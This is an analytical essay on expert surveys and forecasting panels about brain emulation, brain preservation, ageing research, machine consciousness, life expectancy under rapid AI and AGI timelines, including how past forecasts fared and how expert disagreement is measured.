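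A forecaster could still ask a precise question, such as whether 1% of adults in any country will have an implant by 2045 that lets them exchange information with an AI faster than they can speak and listen. Musk and Bostrom could bet on that, but the result wouldn't settle whether people had merged with AI, because Bostrom could say nobody had even if the implants became that common, and Altman could say everybody had even if they didn't.

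## What neuroscientists, ageing researchers, doctors and philosophers say when surveyed

The main surveys of experts cover parts of uploading and life extension. Neuroscientists and doctors have estimated how likely a preserved brain is to keep a person's memories, ageing researchers have tried to define ageing, and philosophers have said whether an uploaded person would still be alive. The surveys don't include a question about when people will merge with AI, perhaps because respondents would not agree on what it meant.

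### What a preserved brain would keep

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

Most of them, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of finer molecular details. If they are right, uploading may be easier, because researchers already know how to map connections. But only 45.6% agreed, and 32.1% disagreed, that anyone could even in principle read a specific memory, such as a password, from a static map of a whole brain detailed down to the states of individual biomolecules.

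These two views are compatible, because a memory might lie entirely in the wiring and still be unreadable to anyone who doesn't know how the brain uses that wiring. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43% chose background on the animal's experiences and mental states. An emulation would be less demanding in this respect, because it only has to reproduce the memory, not decode it. It might still need more than wiring, though, since a majority thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which most existing brain maps leave out.

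Respondents then considered a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the glutaraldehyde method. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median is a poor summary of their views, though, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

They also estimated the probability that an emulation of the animal could, in theory, show the same long-term memories in its behaviour. The median was 40% if researchers had the preserved brain plus recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal while it was alive. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people, since nobody can record most of the neurons in a living human brain. Even that figure assumes detailed measurements of every type of brain cell in the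 species, which do not yet exist for humans.

The estimate for a full emulation is oddly close to that for decoding a few memories, since the emulation would need far more of the animal's memories and so ought to be less likely. Perhaps the extra recordings in the emulation question offset this, or perhaps respondents answered both questions from the same general feeling about whether structure is enough. In optional comments, some described their views on memory as "wild speculation".

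The neuroscientists also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human emulation is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. It is still much later than Kurzweil's forecast of mind back-ups in the mid-2040s. The median neuroscientist gives human emulation a chance well under 10% by then. But only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10%.

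The question did not tell respondents to assume superintelligence, so these dates combine opinions about neuroscience with opinions about AI. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2050, that it would then have a 50% chance of producing a human emulation by 2060, and that nobody would produce one by then without it. She should put the chance of a human emulation by 2060 at 5%. An AI optimist who agrees with her about what superintelligence could do for neuroscience, but gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, would say 45%.

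Self-rated expertise in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling had no significant correlation with respondents' estimates for the preserved brain. The engram specialists' median estimate was 30%, against 50% for the other group, but there were so few specialists that the gap could easily be chance. If specialists knew something that settled the question, their answers should differ clearly from everyone else's. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Their own estimates and their guesses about other neuroscientists' estimates had a correlation of 0.76, the strongest in the survey.

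### What doctors make of revival

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American doctors a related question in October 2025. In the scenario, an elderly patient who wanted preservation has a cardiac arrest, and a team preserves the patient within minutes. Scans and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to its synapses and the positions of key molecules. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough memory and personality would remain for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. On a simpler question, 27.9% found it plausible that preservation could lead to some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible.

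The doctors were less hopeful than the neuroscientists, but they were judging something harder, since the neuroscientists only had to consider memories and emulation. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston attributes the gap to this difference. That may be right, but doctors may also be more sceptical. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups the same question.

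A patient who signs up for preservation today should expect worse odds than the doctors' estimate of 25.5%, because the scenario they were given leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. Teams must legally wait until the patient's heart has stopped and the patient has been declared dead, and by then clots may block the vessels that carry the preserving chemicals. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the estimate with the 22% of people who survive to hospital admission after receiving CPR for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The CPR figure comes from counting patients, but the doctors had no such data to draw on because nobody has ever revived a preserved patient.

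The doctors were much more willing to allow preservation than to believe it would work. 70.7% would let a dying patient have an anticlotting drug to improve preservation, and 58.1% agreed that helping a distressed patient get access to preservation could be compassionate care.

Gizmodo covered the survey under the headline *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds*. Neurosurgeons were slightly more hopeful than other doctors, but the specialties' medians ranged only from about 20% to 30%, and the sample was too small to compare them reliably.

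### What ageing researchers mean by ageing

For *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (2024), Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues surveyed people who attended a 2022 conference on the biology of ageing and received 103 replies. About 30% came from professors, 25% from postdoctoral researchers and 22% from graduate students. No question had an answer that a majority of respondents gave.

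About 30% of respondents defined ageing as a loss of function over time, the most common answer. Others described it as a build-up of damage, a rising risk of illness and death, or a stage of development. Asked what causes ageing, about 30% named damage and other harmful changes, while six people said they didn't know. Opinions on rejuvenation varied even more. Some thought it meant removing damage, others returning to a younger state, and seven lowering biological age.

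Part of this disagreement comes from how Gladyshev and colleagues sorted the written answers. They put loss of function, physical decline and declining health into separate groups, although the people who wrote those answers might have agreed after a short conversation. But they also offered a fixed list of answers to the question of when human ageing begins, and the replies were just as scattered:

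| When ageing begins | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| When eggs and sperm form | 13% |
| Conception | 16.5% |
| Gastrulation, when the embryo first forms layers | 18% |
| Birth | 8% |
| Age 9 | 4% |
| Age 13 | 5% |
| Age 20 | 22% |
| Age 25 | 11% |

Nearly half of respondents think ageing starts before birth, while a third think it starts at 20 or 25, so they are probably not all studying the same process.

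Disagreement over what ageing means is a serious problem for any forecast that someone will "cure" it. Suppose a drug gives 80-year-olds back the strength and memory they had at 50, but they go on dying at the same rate as before. A researcher who defines ageing as loss of function would say the drug had cured it, while one who defines it as a rising risk of death would say the drug had done nothing. Two forecasters who both give a 30% chance of a cure by 2050 might therefore be predicting different events, and two who give 10% and 60% might expect the same outcomes.

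The same difficulty arises even in ordinary cases. Gladyshev and colleagues asked whether someone counts as rejuvenated if they stop smoking and biomarkers then show a drop in their biological age. Slightly more people said no than yes, and only 13 were neutral.

Researchers also back different treatments because they disagree about what causes ageing. Those who blame damage want to repair the damage, while those who blame a biological programme want to switch the programme off. This disagreement makes it hard to say which approach will succeed, though de Grey may be right that medicine doesn't need an agreed cause.

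Forecasters can avoid the problem of definition by asking about deaths, as one question in the survey did. It asked whether the average lifespan in developed countries would rise by at least ten years in the next twenty, and slightly more people agreed than disagreed. That rise would be five years per decade, well above the three that demographers call radical life extension. By the Gompertz law, adding ten years requires a 58% cut in death rates at every age, or a fall of about 4.2% a year for twenty years. The fastest of the recent declines that Bonnet and colleagues found in Western Europe was 2.4% a year.

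Olshansky and colleagues would find that implausible without new treatments for ageing itself, and the ageing researchers who agreed may have been expecting them. Professors were less likely to agree than graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. People who considered ageing a disease were more likely to agree, perhaps because they expect medicine to treat diseases.

### Whether an upload would be conscious and survive

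Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 54% accepted or leaned towards "death", and about 27% accepted or leaned towards "survival". The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

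A philosopher could answer "death" because they think the emulation would feel nothing, or because they think it would be conscious but a different person. The question also doesn't specify whether surgeons replace the brain gradually or all at once, so someone who expects to survive only the gradual version might answer either way.

Some evidence suggests that views about identity explain much of the split. *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that philosophers who think they would survive teleportation also tend to think they would survive uploading. Both usually involve destroying the original body or brain and building something from a record of it. The post also reports only weak correlations among a group of answers that included surviving an upload and expecting future AI systems to be conscious.

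Philosophers were also divided about consciousness. The most popular view among specialists in the philosophy of mind was functionalism, the view most favourable to the idea that an emulation could be conscious, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

People who study machine consciousness are more hopeful. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) and 18 specialists in AI research and policy. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that people will ever create one, and a 65% chance that this will happen by 2100.

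The participants thought brain simulations were the type of computer system most likely to be capable of experience. Their median estimate was 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems such as chatbots. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine learning systems. The results are consistent because nobody has yet emulated even a worm, while people are already building machine learning systems on a huge scale.

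The order of the questions may have affected some answers. When one participant reached the question about brain simulations, they began to think their earlier estimate for digital minds in general had been too low, because they had really been thinking about machine learning. Many participants also allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent anyone from building a digital mind, so the 65% is lower than it would be if they had assumed that civilisation survives.

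Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put similar questions to a much larger sample, 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. In May 2024, the median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that this would never happen was 10%, but the mean was 29%, so a minority must have thought it much more likely.

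The two surveys' medians for 2100 are close, at 65% and 70%, which is some evidence that Caviola and Saad's 67 respondents were not just enthusiasts. But Caviola and Saad counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, while Dreksler and colleagues counted any subjective experience. The stricter definition should have produced a lower figure, so Caviola and Saad's respondents may be more optimistic than they appear.

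Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 825 American adults, whose median estimate for 2100 was 60%. If technical knowledge of AI helped people much in judging machine consciousness, the researchers' answers should differ more from the public's. The answers may be similar because both groups are guessing from the same films and news stories.

### Who chose to answer

In the surveys of neuroscientists and AI researchers, the great majority of the people invited did not reply. The response rates were 12.1% for the engram specialists, 7.3% for the other neuroscientists and 6.2% for the AI researchers. Such low rates would do little harm if people ignored their email at random, but an interest in the subject can make a big difference. As an invented example, suppose 30% of neuroscientists think uploading is likely to work, and they are twice as likely to reply as the others. Among those who reply,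 the share would be:

(30% × 2) / (30% × 2 + 70% × 1) = 46%

The organisers of both surveys reduced this risk by telling the neuroscientists only that their survey was about memory, and the AI researchers only that theirs was about AI. People could still leave once they saw the questions, and 82 of the 312 neuroscientists did not finish.

The doctors' survey is more exposed to self-selection bias. Its title mentioned "preservation procedures post declaration of death", and doctors on an online platform could choose whether to take part, for $28 or $43. It has no meaningful response rate because nobody knows how many doctors saw the invitation and ignored it. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, possibly because learning about the procedure made them more hopeful, or because hopeful doctors were more likely to read about it.

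Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and professional contacts, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously. A different mix of participants could clearly have changed the overall result, because estimates varied widely between groups. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. The forecasters' figure is unreliable because there were only seven of them.

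The people who ran the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors have a stake in the results. Emil Kendziorra heads a company that preserves people after death, and Andrew McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains. Zeleznikow-Johnston writes openly of wanting preservation to work, and invites sceptics to repeat the doctors' survey. McKenzie reasonably argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* for asking a large group, because the public can't know how far to trust any one person's analysis. The team published its questions and data, so outsiders can check the counts. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of questions, such as asking doctors about a perfect procedure instead of the ones patients receive.

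### Comparing the fields

It is tempting to combine these surveys into one estimate for uploading. The neuroscientists gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for an emulation, the digital minds experts an 88% chance that a brain simulation could have experiences, and about 27% of philosophers thought that an upload would survive:

0.40 × 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.095, or about 10%

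That figure means very little. The 27% is the share of philosophers who answered "survival", not a probability, and any one of them might be 55% or 99% sure. Anyone who thinks the person survives has presumably accepted that the emulation is conscious, so the calculation counts doubts about consciousness twice. The neuroscientists were also considering an animal under ideal conditions, not a human patient.

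In these surveys, few neuroscientists considered human brain emulation practically impossible, and few digital minds experts or AI researchers ruled out conscious machines. The neuroscientists gave little support to Kurzweil's dates. Respondents were most doubtful that a particular person would live again. More doctors found revival implausible than plausible, and twice as many philosophers chose "death" as chose "survival".

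Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask the neuroscientists whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person, and the PhilPapers question assumed that a brain could be emulated. Gladyshev and colleagues did not ask ageing researchers whether anyone would live to 150 or when escape velocity might arrive, and only two or three respondents named radical lifespan extension as the field's most important unanswered question. None of these surveys asked the people who build or implant brain–computer interfaces whether a brain and an AI could work as one mind.

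The surveys' most important omission is superintelligence. An ageing researcher who doubts that lifespans will rise by ten years over the next two decades might change her answer if she had to assume that AI would soon do a century's worth of biology in a decade, or she might say that the trials would still take too long. Without her answer to that question, we can't tell from these surveys whether she disagrees with Amodei about biology or only about AI.

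## What forecasting panels predict, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks participants to forecast how long Americans will live if AI advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute began this three-year project in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month.

### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) survey 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

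LEAP's "expert" forecasts of life expectancy come mostly from people who know a lot about AI or its effects but have no special knowledge of ageing, because the institute did not set out to recruit demographers, ageing researchers or neuroscientists.

For most quantities, panellists give a median, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and a figure on either side with a one-in-four chance of being passed. They also write down their reasons. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute ties some rewards to a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of:

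0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she exaggerates and says 100%, her expected penalty rises to 0.30. The penalty works well for questions that are answered within a year or two, but it gives panellists little reason to be careful about the year 2100, because they will probably die before those forecasts can be scored.

Of the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

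### Life expectancy with slow and rapid AI

LEAP's tenth survey ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US period life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The figure of 79 is for 2023, so the forecasts cover 77 years. The institute also gives the gain for the 77 years before 2023, which makes comparison easy:

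| Period | Life expectancy | Gain | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 to 2023 | 66 to 79 | 13 years | 1.7 years |
| 2023 to 2100, slow AI | 79 to 85 | 6 years | 0.8 years |
| 2023 to 2100, rapid AI | 79 to 95 | 16 years | 2.1 years |
| 2023 to 2100 at the demographers' threshold | 79 to 102 | 23 years | 3.0 years |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects US life expectancy to rise by only three years more than it did over the previous 77 years. That falls short of radical life extension as demographers define it.

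Under the Gompertz law, the forecast looks even more modest. Adding 16 years requires a 75% cut in death rates, or 1.8% a year over 77 years. That rate is within the range Bonnet and colleagues found in Western Europe before today's AI existed, and far below the roughly 8.3% a year needed for escape velocity.

Life expectancy could rise much faster than its 77-year average for part of that time. Suppose it rose slowly to 83 by 2040, then by five years per decade to 93 by 2060, and then almost stopped rising. It would still end the century at about 95. The forecast of 95 therefore rules out radical gains that last all century, but not a short burst of them.

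A median forecast also doesn't show how likely experts think extreme outcomes are. In the same survey, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, but also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more. Similarly, someone whose median forecast for life expectancy is 95 might think there is a small chance it will reach 120.

Many panellists wrote that they expected the gains to go disproportionately to people with higher incomes, which would hold down the national average. Optimists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that all Americans could afford. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the US could gain years just by catching up. None of these reasons involves slowing ageing itself.

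The panellists think AI can improve health. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023, and the median expert expects 500,000 such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. But many doubted that new treatments would account for much of the difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

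### What "rapid" means

In LEAP's "rapid" scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues say this is the closest of their three scenarios to what the heads of AI companies predict. In 2025, the average expert gave it a 23% chance, though critics dispute what that question measured.

Neither 85 nor 95 is a forecast of how long people would live after superintelligence. Someone imagining the rapid scenario might think that AI will stop improving soon after 2030, while someone imagining the slow one might expect superintelligence in 2060, leaving forty years for it to affect life expectancy. To test Amodei's claim directly, the institute would have to describe his "powerful AI" and ask for life expectancy ten years after it arrived.

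The panel has also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which LEAP defines as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. This standard is demanding, but well short of greatly exceeding the best experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

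The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, because the 50% chance by that date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the chance of that is 80%. The overall chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

Older surveys show how much such dates depend on when and how people are asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports:

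| When asked | What AI must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

The last two rows come from the same survey. The dates for AI doing every task and automating every occupation are 56 years apart, even though the two milestones sound almost identical. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

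AI researchers' forecasts no longer fit Müller and Bostrom's complaint that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. In 2016 the researchers expected to wait 45 years, and in 2024 they expected to wait 18, so the expected wait fell by 27 years over an eight-year period. One would expect such a fall if the predicted AI were coming, but it doesn't prove that it is.

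Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon AI that could do the work of most professions would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A LEAP panellist who agrees with those figures and expects AGI in 2050 could easily think that superintelligence will have only a few decades to affect death rates before 2100.

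### Public forecasts

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, has a question on when some country will reach a life expectancy of 100, *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019). In March 2025, the median prediction from 103 forecasters was 2060. They gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2045 and a 31% chance that it would happen after 2075.

Life expectancy in Japan is about 85. To reach 100 by 2060, it would have to rise by 15 years over 35 years, or 4.3 years per decade. That is well above both the demographers' threshold and the historical record of 2.5 years per decade. At 2.5 years per decade, Japan would reach 100 around 2085.

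The Metaculus forecasters are much more hopeful than LEAP's experts, even though the LEAP experts were told to assume rapid AI. Life expectancy in Japan is now about six years higher than in the US. If that gap lasted, LEAP's median forecast of 95 for the US in 2100 would imply about 101 in Japan. The median Metaculus forecast is that a country will reach roughly that level in 2060. Part of the difference may be that Metaculus counts any country, including a tiny one whose residents are mostly rich. Metaculus forecasters may also be unusually interested in long lives, since they chose to forecast them.

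Views on emulation differ even more between groups. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence included whole brain emulation, but none of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did. The question was about routes to AI, so researchers who left emulation out could still have thought it possible.

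Müller and Bostrom also published a previously unreleased poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. It asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of 89 people, about half said we already did or would within 50 years, 29% said it would take a hundred years or more, and 21% said never. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 put human emulation at about 2125, which is within the range of the 2006 answers.

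### Predictions that came too early

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. US life expectancy that year was about 79, roughly two years higher than two decades earlier.

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half of the 2009 predictions true, and later found more than half of those for 2019 plainly false. Some of the gap between his grades and theirs comes from vague wording, since one grader can mark a prediction right because a device exists while another marks it wrong because hardly anyone owns one. The forecast of a life expectancy "over 100", however, was wrong on any reading.

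Kurzweil's forecasts about computers have held up much better. At the same 2006 conference, 82% of respondents thought that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. His date for human-level AI, 2029, was far outside the mainstream then and is much less so now. But his record on medicine is more relevant to whether his forecast of escape velocity can be trusted. His date for escape velocity slipped by about two years between 2024 and 2025, so the wait isn't getting shorter.

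De Grey's forecasts are harder to score because he attached conditions. In the mid-2000s he said that with enough money, researchers could convincingly rejuvenate old mice in about ten years. Twenty years later nobody has done so, but the funding never reached the level he asked for, so the forecast was never tested. In the early 2020s he gave a 50% chance that people would reach longevity escape velocity by about 2036. That date is within the range of 25 to 100 years he gave in 2004, which covers most of this century.

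Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, made a more precise forecast at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009. He said that his team could build a model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed the Human Brain Project, which he had proposed. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons, and the team had not built a model of one by 2019.

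The Chinese model of 2023 did not fulfill Markram's prediction, even four years late. It had 86 billion simple neurons, but it did not copy anyone's brain and could not have given a talk. Markram was half joking about the hologram, but it was a better test than the number of neurons.

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad suggested that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky bet against him, and each put $150 into a fund for the winner's heirs. They doubled their stakes in 2016. Austad's heirs win if anyone has reached 150 with a sound mind by 2150.

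The bet uses the futurists' sense of radical life extension, since one person living long enough would win it for Austad. He could win even if LEAP's median expert is right about an average of 95. Nobody now alive has passed 122, so Austad can't win before the mid-2050s, and Olshansky can't win until 2150. The bet doesn't show how far apart they are, because at even stakes Austad need only think the chance is above 50% and Olshansky that it is below. $300 is also a small amount to pay for making a point in public.

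### Predictions that came too late

Experts on AI have recently made the opposite mistake. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50%, and another quarter said 10% or less.

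Panellists with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, and that the rest needed new concepts. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to work on them.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He found the proof with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that work on Lean certified it the next day (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge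 solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Almost nobody had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version in October, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never thought he would live to see even that (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026)).

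LEAP's question is technically still open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof published in early 2027 could not count before 2029. The one prize awarded so far came seven years after the proof. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

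Some of the low forecasts were therefore due to the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains that he gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of that rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, partly because the head of DeepMind had said that his company was close to a solution. The panel was less wrong about the mathematics than its 20% suggests, though many panellists also doubted that the mathematics would be solved.

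One surprise would not prove much, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Better evidence is that the errors were mostly in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

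Another example comes from LEAP's own spring 2026 survey, in which experts forecast AI's record on a benchmark of software tasks. The benchmark measures the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

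### From mathematics to medicine

If experts were too slow about mathematics, they may be too slow about lifespans as well. How far that follows depends on which part of the forecast was wrong. An expert's overall forecast of life expectancy combines the chance of rapid AI with the effect that rapid AI would have on health. As a simplified example, suppose a panellist gives rapid AI a 25% chance and slow AI 75%, and accepts LEAP's two medians:

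25% × 95 + 75% × 85 = 87.5

If she raises her probability of rapid AI to 75% because of the Riemann proof, her forecast rises to 92.5. Even certainty would raise it only to 95. To get near 150, she would have to change her mind about what AI can do for health, and a theorem is weak evidence about that.

Still, the panellists' underestimate of AI in mathematics is some evidence about their medical forecasts, because they may also have underestimated what "rapid AI" could do in medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, said that people had named proving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's article says he may be right, but that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI might prove the hardest theorems and still be poor at planning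 a wedding, and worse at planning a forty-year study of ageing.

In an earlier tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress but overestimated how quickly climate technology would improve. Climate technology is more like medicine than mathematics in that it has to be built and installed in the physical world.

LEAP's forecasts for drugs come from the same survey as its forecasts for the Millennium problems, so they offer a fairer comparison. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 1.6% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. This was one of the few questions on which they were clearly more optimistic than the experts. A panellist with a low forecast noted that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started a Phase 3 trial. Rentosertib has since started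 one, in China. In the fourteen months after the survey, AI solved its first two Millennium problems, and the most advanced AI-discovered drug moved up one stage.

Superforecasters' skill is also least proven over the long time spans that matter here. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The year 2100 is about 90 times further off than 300 days. The drug forecast for 2027 can be checked much sooner. If AI-discovered drugs take far more than 1.6% of those sales, that will be stronger evidence than any theorem could provide that experts underestimate the speed of progress in medicine as well.

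## How disagreement among experts is measured and reported

If a group's median forecast is that Americans will live to 95 on average by 2100, its members may all be fairly sure of a figure near 95, may all be very unsure, or may be split between two camps that firmly expect 85 and 105. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

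Within-forecaster uncertainty is how widely one expert's own probabilities are spread. Between-forecaster disagreement is how far apart different experts' forecasts are. Statisticians can measure both with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They first pool the forecasts, which amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing a number from that expert's range. The variance of the pool splits exactly into two parts:

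total variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The mean of the individual variances measures uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures disagreement. Suppose three invented experts forecast US life expectancy in 2100. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows roughly how far from her own mean each expert thinks the truth could easily be:

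| Expert | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance of her mean from 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Beth | 90 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Clara | 110 | 15 | 225 | 225 |
| Average | 95 | | 91.7 | 116.7 |

The total variance is 91.7 + 116.7 = 208.3 (after rounding), of which uncertainty makes up 44% and disagreement 56%. Clara accounts for most of both. Without her, the total would be only 31, and uncertainty would make up 80% of it. Because the formula squares distances, one very optimistic expert can produce a high disagreement score in a group that mostly agrees.

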